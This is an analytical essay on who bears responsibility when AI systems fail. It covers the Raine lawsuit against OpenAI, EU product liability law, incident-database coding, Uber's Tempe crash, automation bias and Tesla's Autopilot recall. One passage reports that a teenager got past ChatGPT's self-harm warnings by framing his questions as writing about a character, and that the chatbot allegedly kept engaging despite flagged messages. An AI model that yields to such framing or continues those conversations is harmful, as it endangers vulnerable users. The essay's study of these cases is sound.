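In the Tesla case, the people who were hurt had done nothing wrong. The problem is harder when the developer blames the person who died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes claims of both strict product liability and negligence, each covering ChatGPT's design and the failure to warn. They can therefore win by proving either that ChatGPT was defective or that OpenAI was careless.

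The parents allege that OpenAI weakened safeguards that would have ended conversations about self-harm, cut short its safety testing, and did nothing when its monitoring repeatedly flagged their son's messages. Their product claim, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

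OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In a response that Futurism quotes, the company attributes the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms forbid using the service for self-harm. It said that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had found information elsewhere, and that he got past warnings by saying he was writing about a character. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". In a statement that Bloomberg's Metz reported, he said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act".

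Some of the five kinds of use on OpenAI's list help its defence more than others. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. That will be hard to show here, because a company that bans conversations about self-harm in its terms and trains its model to respond to them has plainly foreseen them. Safety standards similarly call for designers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

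OpenAI's arguments about causation are stronger. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, although they make exceptions. If Raine had a history of suicidal thoughts and other sources of information, OpenAI could also argue that the death might have happened anyway. Even if OpenAI loses on causation, a California jury can reduce the damages by the percentage of fault it assigns to Raine. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they are evidence both that the safeguards worked many times and that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

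OpenAI has since introduced parental controls, in September 2025, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, according to its post *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later improvements as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise put off making them. California doesn't apply that rule to strict liability, so the parents may be able to use the changes to support their strict liability claim but not their negligence claim. In the same post, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement because the first filings in such cases often leave out important facts.

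The main ruling so far is procedural. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge joined the Raine case with others that accuse ChatGPT of harming users' mental health, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The order (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026) put the cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, whether OpenAI was negligent or whether Raine misused the service. By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected 50 or more and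 that the litigation could last for years.

Eight state attorneys general took another route on October 14, when they sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states also object to the company's description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Such a claim doesn't depend on whether a particular user was at fault, because the alleged wrong is the gap between what the company promised and what it sold. The states also cite whistleblowers to show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, which resembles the foreseeability argument in a negligence case.

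### The European Union's new rules

The EU has settled by legislation whether software counts as a product, an issue American courts are still arguing about. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

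Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after the sale, and the needs of its intended users. The preamble extends foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse caused by lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children. If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts must also consider any failure to do so. That could help a patient whose sepsis the alarm missed, although an alarm accurately advertised as detecting 90% of cases might still be as safe as anyone was entitled to expect.

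The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The maker remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time, which is harder to show than that its own engineers took reasonable care.

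The injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation, but a third party's fault can't. If a crash like the one in Florida happened in the EU with a car that the Directive covers, the victims could recover all their compensatory damages from the manufacturer, even if the driver was mostly to blame. The manufacturer would then have to pursue the driver for his share. In a case like Raine's, a court could reduce the award for the user's own fault, but it would also have to consider teenagers' foreseeable behavior when deciding whether the chatbot was defective.

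Liability for chatbots may still be disputed in Europe, because the Directive's preamble says that information is not a product. A company could argue that its software worked properly and that only the information it produced was wrong. The Directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a client who lost a lawsuit because of an invented citation would have no claim under it against the chatbot's maker. The client could still sue the lawyer for negligence. The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so such claims are still governed by national law.

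## Can the causes of real failures be sorted into machine and human?

Courts decide who was at fault for a particular death or injury, but regulators and safety researchers want to know whether AI failures in general come mostly from machines or from people, so that they can decide which kind of prevention to focus on. Several groups have tried to find out by labelling the causes of many failures.

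### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest attempt is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They labelled each risk by the entity that causes it, by intent, and by whether it arises before or after deployment.

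A risk counts as AI-caused if it comes from a decision or action by an AI system, and as human-caused if it comes from one by people. The label "other" covers risks that arise from the interaction of the two, as well as descriptions too vague to classify. Of the 1,725 risks, 1,480 had enough detail to code. About 42% were AI-caused, 38% human-caused and 21% "other" (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and the descriptions of the rest didn't make the intent clear.

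A single team member coded each risk and discussed it with the others where necessary. Coders followed the wording of the frameworks and tried not to guess what the writers had meant. That rule is sensible, but it makes the label depend on phrasing. A risk worded as "alarms that miss sepsis" would count under AI, and one worded as "hospitals that install untested alarms" would count under humans, though both could describe the same death. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people outside the team would choose the same labels.

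The percentages also count descriptions of risk, not events. A risk that ten frameworks mention can count ten times, and one that has harmed thousands of people counts no more than one that has never happened. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are. The 42% therefore reflects the risks that frameworks describe, which may be quite different from the failures that occur.

Even so, Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the labels to choose remedies, with training requirements for human-caused risks and technical standards for AI-caused ones. The suggestion is worth testing because few people have stated so clearly how the division between machine and human is supposed to guide action.

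Sorting causes into machine and human is a problem even in hypothetical cases, because human causes can need different remedies. Deliberate misuse and a developer's choice of poor training data are both human causes. A training course won't stop a fraudster from cloning someone's voice, and a technical standard for data would probably do more than a course to prevent the developer's poor choice. Slattery and colleagues themselves tell developers that many "AI risks" require human intervention during design, development or governance.

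### Records of real incidents

The AI Incident Database records past events. People submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. By June 17, 2026, it held 1,505 incidents, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). The database hosts several coding schemes, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes those that classify why an incident happened from those that classify the harm it caused. MIT's labels for entity and intent classify why an incident happened.

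*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to read the reports on each incident, assign MIT's labels and write a short reason for each choice. The table compares the tool's results for 988 incidents with the repository's coding.

| Label | Repository (1,480 descriptions) | Incident database (988 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 42% | 71% |
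| Caused by humans | 38% | 28% |
| Other cause | 21% | 1% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Other or unclear intent | about 30% | 1% |

The fall in "other cause" from 21% to 1% (eight incidents) is hard to believe, because real events are unlikely to be that much easier to classify than descriptions of risk. The database's definition may explain part of the fall. It says "other" covers causes that are ambiguous or neither human nor AI, and doesn't mention interaction between the two. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* identifies 695 incidents, from this database and a similar one, in which the failure arose between an AI agent and the people who used or encountered it. The paper uses a broad criterion, under which a pedestrian "encounters" a car, and a larger pool of records, but these differences don't easily explain the gap between 695 incidents and eight.

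Oddly, the tool must also have labeled AI as the cause of at least 127 intentional incidents, because it marked 416 incidents as intentional but only 281 as human-caused and eight as "other". Some of these may involve systems that people built to deceive, which the scheme counts as intentional. A regulator who followed the suggestion would respond to all of them with technical standards, even where a person intended the harm.

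The MIT AI Risk Repository also publishes charts of the results. Its *Incident overview* classifies about half of all reported incidents as intentional. Its *Incident timeline* shows the share attributed to humans rising every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness falls. The number of technical failures could still have grown. If they made up 60 of 100 incidents in one year and 90 of 300 a few years later, their share would halve while their number rose by half. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, so a large increase in deepfakes could explain much of the trend.

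The tracker's makers say that their tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. How reassuring that is depends on how well experts agree. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assigns each of 1,331 incidents involving children one primary failure mode, the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. On a sample of 150, the coders' agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, where 1 is perfect. At 0.67, coders disagree about a third as often as they would by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from scores below 0.8. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two researchers who coded 874 incidents by type of failure reached 0.71 on a similar scale in an early round.

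Coders who agree may also all be wrong, because they read the same news stories, which give few details. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that two car collisions can receive the same labels for harm and technical cause even though their triggers were quite different. In *RiskNet* (2026), Zhang, Ye and colleagues built a collection from hundreds of millions of source records and gave each incident one label for entity and one for intent, but even that much data can't supply causes that reporters never learned.

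Reporters and editors also influence which incidents get into the database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6% of its incidents, probably partly because they are famous. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that coverage of AI risks across 27 countries varied with the political leaning of news outlets. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats such databases as a reasonable lower bound on most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. A lower bound on the total doesn't establish the ratio of machine to human causes, since the missing incidents may have a different mix.

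The database may also be tilted towards technical causes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) traces this to the model for the database, which was incident reporting in aviation, and to its focus on failures of implementation. News coverage could add to the tilt, because a self-driving car that hits someone is news within hours, while a manager's decision to drop a safety check usually stays unknown until an investigator finds it.

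### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* holds 25 reports on the crash and labels it under four coding schemes. Under MIT's scheme, the database lists the cause as AI, the intent as unintentional and the type of risk as a lack of capability or robustness. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months and reached a different conclusion. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was looking at her phone.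 The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state's weak supervision.

Good evidence supports both labels. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 miles an hour. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle" and "other". It changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact, then briefly returned to "other", and never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

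The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, though the car didn't alert her when the delay began. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. By a rough calculation, braking at the software's limit of 0.71 g for the whole remaining distance would have cut that to about 17, although Uber would also have had to relax a second limit on how quickly the braking could build up.

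The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

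The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

Uber had made the operator's inattention more likely and harder to notice. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras that faced the operators, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

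| What went wrong | Where the problem lay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The software lost track of Herzberg | Software design | Keep an object's history when its classification changes, and allow for jaywalking |
| The car held back hard braking | A design choice to limit false alarms | End the delay, and brake even if it only softens the impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | An engineering decision with a technical reason | Change the radar frequency and set priorities between the systems |
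| The operator watched her phone | Human conduct | A second operator, more training, and a camera that detects distraction |
| Nobody checked the operators | Management | A safety department and routine monitoring |
| Arizona didn't review Uber's plans | Regulation | An application that experts assess before testing starts |

Uber adopted the first five remedies, and the NTSB recommended the last. Even Herzberg's decision to cross there led to a physical remedy. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, next to signs prohibiting crossing, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

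A regulator who relied on MIT's label might have responded to the crash with a technical standard for the software. That would have been worthwhile, since in Uber's own simulation the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. But the standard would not have made the operator watch the road.

If the regulator had gone by the NTSB's probable cause and required training, it would have required something the operator had already received in a three-week programme. The course for operators included practice with motorised dummies that stood in for jaywalkers, so Uber had trained its staff for a hazard that it hadn't programmed the car to expect. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge or experience as a factor. Uber did expand its training afterwards, but it also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system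 that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera is a technical remedy for a human failure. Switching off the Volvo's automatic braking was the reverse, a human decision made for a technical reason, and Uber could switch it on again only after its engineers had worked with Volvo's on the radar.

The bigger problem with choosing one label is that any one of several changes would probably have saved Herzberg. An attentive operator could have stopped in time, and Volvo's braking would probably have avoided hitting her, as would the later software. A jury can split responsibility into shares that add up to 100%, but causes can't be divided like this, because when any one of three changes would have prevented a death, each of the three failures accounts for the whole death.

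American regulators also separate machine from human, with the federal government traditionally overseeing vehicles and the states overseeing drivers. The Uber crash exposed a gap in this division. The NTSB warned that it may not suit test cars, where it can be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control. Safety reports to the federal government were voluntary. Arizona had just begun to require a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside, but Uber didn't have to file one because its car had an operator.

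### Reason's layers and Leveson's controls

Accident researchers would have expected several causes. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, the psychologist James Reason described safety as a series of defences, each with weaknesses, like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures by the people closest to the event, such as an operator who looks at her phone. Others are latent conditions that designers and managers created long before, such as the decision to put only one person in the car.

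Latent conditions, such as missing defences, can make a crash much more likely. Suppose a test car has four defences, each of which fails independently in one dangerous situation out of ten. All four fail together once in 10,000 such situations. If the company removes two, the rate rises to one in 100, even though the remaining two work as well as before. After a crash, investigators will find that the last defence failed, and they may well blame the person who was supposed to provide it.

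In Tempe, Uber had removed the second operator, disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and limited what its own software could do in an emergency. The defences weren't independent either. The NTSB noted that people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails, so better software could make the operator less attentive.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem and objects to explaining accidents mainly as chains of failures. Software, operators, managers and regulators each control part of a system, and each needs an accurate model of that part and feedback to keep the model accurate. Accidents occur when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed.

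Leveson's account fits the braking delay especially well. The software did what Uber had designed it to do, so a reliability test could not have found a fault. The delay was dangerous because it relied on an operator who was not alerted when it began. Managers relied on operators to watch the road but seldom checked the recordings that would have shown operators failing to do so. Slattery and colleagues cite Leveson when they concede that their labels are a simplification, because many risks come from interactions between people and AI.

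The two theories can lead to different remedies. A company following Reason's would restore a missing defence, such as the second operator, while one following Leveson's would ask what information each person and program needed, such as when the car was holding back its brakes. Neither theory gives investigators an obvious place to stop. They can trace almost any accident back to a manager, then a budget, then competition between companies, until so many people and organisations share responsibility that nobody has to act.

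### What single labels are still good for

Nobody can spend 20 months investigating each of 1,505 incidents. Single labels are quick to assign and good enough for many cases. When a criminal clones a voice to trick someone out of their savings, "human" and "intentional" describe the cause fairly well and suggest that defences against misuse are needed. A sharp rise in such cases would be worth knowing about even if a fifth of the labels were wrong. The Tempe crash is also unusually well documented, and we can't infer from one case how many other incidents have such mixed causes.

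A label can also help engineers choose a first remedy, as long as nobody treats that remedy as the last. If the crash had been labeled "lack of robustness", engineers would have looked at the software that tracked Herzberg, which had real faults to repair. But Uber didn't need a label to take the most urgent step, which was to stop testing on public roads. It did so the day after the crash, before anyone had established the cause.

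A database meant for choosing lasting remedies could record more than one cause per incident. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* allowed more than one type of failure per incident, and *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which draws on 202 incidents, classifies causes separately from the entities responsible. With labels like these, the Tempe crash would count under software, braking, supervision and regulation, and the causes' shares of all incidents would add up to more than 100%. News reports will often lack the detail for this many labels. Companies hold much of that detail, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents.

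## When people trust AI too much, is the user or the design at fault?

Over-reliance is hard to classify as either a technical or an ethical risk, because the system makes a mistake and a person then fails to catch it. Few people would excuse the operator in Tempe, who was watching a television show instead of the road. It is less clear that a doctor has done anything wrong by accepting a plausible but mistaken diagnosis from software that has been right all week.

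### How over-reliance develops

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained it as a problem of how people divide their attention. If a sepsis alarm has been right every night for a month, a nurse with eight patients will probably spend her time on problems that no machine is monitoring, and on most nights that is a sensible choice.

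*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A nurse who gives antibiotics because of a false alarm makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a feverish, confused patient because no alarm sounded. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because nothing prompts her to check.

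Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that a radiologist can check a highlighted spot on a scan by looking at it. Checking a written diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as making one. Language models also write in the same confident style whatever the subject, so a user who doesn't know the field has few clues that an answer is wrong.

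Better performance can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer, who sees mistakes every day, catches 80% of them. Errors then get through in 2 cases out of 100. If the supplier cuts the error rate to 3%, and the reviewer, who now seldom sees a mistake, catches only 20%, errors get through in 2.4 cases out of 100. These catch rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If the reviewer still caught half of the errors, only 1.5 in 100 cases would go wrong unnoticed. The effect is also limited, because a system that is wrong in 1% of cases can't let errors through in more than 1%, even if nobody checks it.

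Some experiments probably exaggerate how much people over-trust AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who try to finish many small tasks quickly and had no stake in the judgments they made, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Experiments with doctors are therefore more informative, though even these mostly use written cases with no patient at risk.

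### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI.

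Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The reviewers who scored them did not know which advice each doctor had received. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so the difference on those cases would be about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the rest.

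Over-reliance may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case. Doctors who recognised and ignored a planted error would still have lacked that help. A study of 223 health professionals better separates the harm done by wrong advice from the lack of correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises the study as finding that wrong AI advice pushed their diagnostic accuracy significantly below its baseline.

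The Pakistani trial is also weaker evidence against training than it first appears because, as Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group. The course did not prevent the harm, but untrained doctors might have done worse.

A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

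That is a useful improvement, but the light gave doctors a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful, because three other language models had rated the advice. Other models may easily spot an error a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's advice, but they are less likely to spot a mistake they would have made themselves. The doctors also received both warnings together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

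In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists responded to mistakes that GPT-4 made by itself. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed its first choice 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning, or a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, followed a wrong diagnosis only about 30% of the time. The step-by-step group was also 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI.

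The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it produced a list and in only four when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Other research on explanations is also mixed. *Trusting the Tool* concludes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. It also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it, although this takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

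### The Swedish mammography trial

Sharing work with an AI can still improve the result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 105,934 Swedish women were randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With AI, software estimated the risk and highlighted suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones.

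Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by about 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this could be due to chance.

The results in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) are a reason for some caution. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer appeared in that group over the following two years (82 against 93). Some of the additional cancers might have appeared later, and others might never have harmed anyone. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It also tested one AI system with fairly experienced radiologists, so a clinic with new staff might not get the same results.

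Sánchez suggests that the AI helped because the task was narrow and the radiologists could check a highlighted area with little effort. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the trial neither tested it nor ruled out over-reliance. In a much smaller British study, ten readers found 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39% of the same cancers when they used an AI that had missed them.

Both results can be true. Suppose an AI highlights 85 of 100 cancers, and radiologists then find 90% of those but only 40% of the other 15. They will find about 82, more than the 74 they might have found alone, even though they have become worse at finding the ones the AI misses. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a system and still look for ways to reduce the over-reliance.

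### The argument that the user is to blame

The user is often the last person who can stop a mistake, and may have agreed to watch for one. The lawyers who filed invented citations, for instance, could have looked the cases up. If users could always blame the software, they would have less reason to check its output.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, took a similar view of Tesla's Autopilot at first. In May 2016, a Tesla driver using Autopilot in Florida died when his car hit a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) estimated that the lorry should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. Tesla's manual told drivers to stay fully attentive, and each time they switched on Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, a message reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. NHTSA found no defect, though it reserved the right to investigate again.

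Sometimes a driver overrides the system rather than just failing to watch it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla crash into a Texas house that killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He now faces a criminal charge, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*. A better attention warning might not have prevented the crash, because he was not leaving the driving to Autopilot.

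### The argument that the design is to blame

If one radiologist in 100 follows a piece of wrong advice from an AI, it makes sense to ask what that radiologist did wrong. It is harder to call someone negligent for a mistake that most trained colleagues make. If most of them follow the advice when they see a ranked list, but far fewer do when they see the reasoning, the designers should reconsider the list.

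Users also may not know how much trust a system deserves. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis alarm, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes an outside study of 38,455 hospital stays that found the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who sees one alert at a time can't work out these rates at the bedside, so telling her to trust the alarm only as much as it deserves would not have helped.

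In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest human, even when that person had little control over it. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice handling such a failure.

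Elish's idea is a useful warning for organisations that treat adding a person to an automated process as human oversight. Suppose a hospital gives a doctor 400 AI recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the record. She has the authority to reject any of them, but not enough time to work out which ones she should. If the hospital then blames her for an error that gets through, she is in a moral crumple zone.

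The idea applies less well to someone who had the time and means to prevent the harm. The Tempe operator had a brake pedal and a clear road ahead, so few people would say she had no control. Uber's failings reduce her share of the blame but don't remove it.

### Foreseeable misuse in standards and law

Safety engineers don't need to settle who is to blame before they act, because they treat predictable human error as a condition the design must handle, like rain or a worn part. Guide 51's rule on reasonably foreseeable misuse has this purpose, and it plainly covers a nurse who stops checking on patients because the alarm is silent.

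ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers driving systems that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as specified and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Engineers who follow the standard consider how such limits combine with foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver stops watching the road or uses a motorway system in a city. The standard excludes deliberate abuse that clearly violates the intended use, which probably includes hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the sensor registers a driver's hands.

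The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse much as Guide 51 does, but adds misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI. Companies that provide high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, education and medicine, must assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse. They must reduce those risks in much the same order as in Guide 51, starting with design as far as technically feasible, and train deployers where appropriate.

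The Act also names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on this kind of judgement, so a warning about automation bias would be a weak remedy on its own.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The new date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would probably include a sepsis alarm. Cars are mostly exempt because the EU approves them under separate rules.

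The standards require designers to reduce risk to a tolerable level, not to eliminate it. This partly answers the objection that almost any mistake looks foreseeable after it has happened. A designer's foreseeing a mistake also doesn't excuse the user who makes it. Drivers who watch films at the wheel are at fault even if the carmaker knew some would, but the carmaker is in a much better position to protect the people they might hit.

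### Tesla's Autopilot recall

By 2023, NHTSA's view had changed considerably since 2017. It had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially reported to be in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), 467 of them fell into three patterns. In 211, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering, and in 145 the car left a slippery road. NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

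NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) contains evidence for blaming the user and for blaming the design. In the 109 frontal crashes with sufficient data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 and for less than two seconds in only eight. Most drivers therefore had time to react. Yet they had passed Tesla's attention checks, which means the checks were failing to detect inattention.

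NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a capable system with weak checks on the driver. If a driver turned the wheel slightly to correct the car, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Tesla's design could therefore discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to expect too much.

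NHTSA concluded only that a pattern of avoidable crashes amounted to a safety defect. These findings don't establish that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because nobody could calculate a reliable crash rate without a full count of crashes and of the miles driven. Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which airbags or similar devices had gone off, and airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

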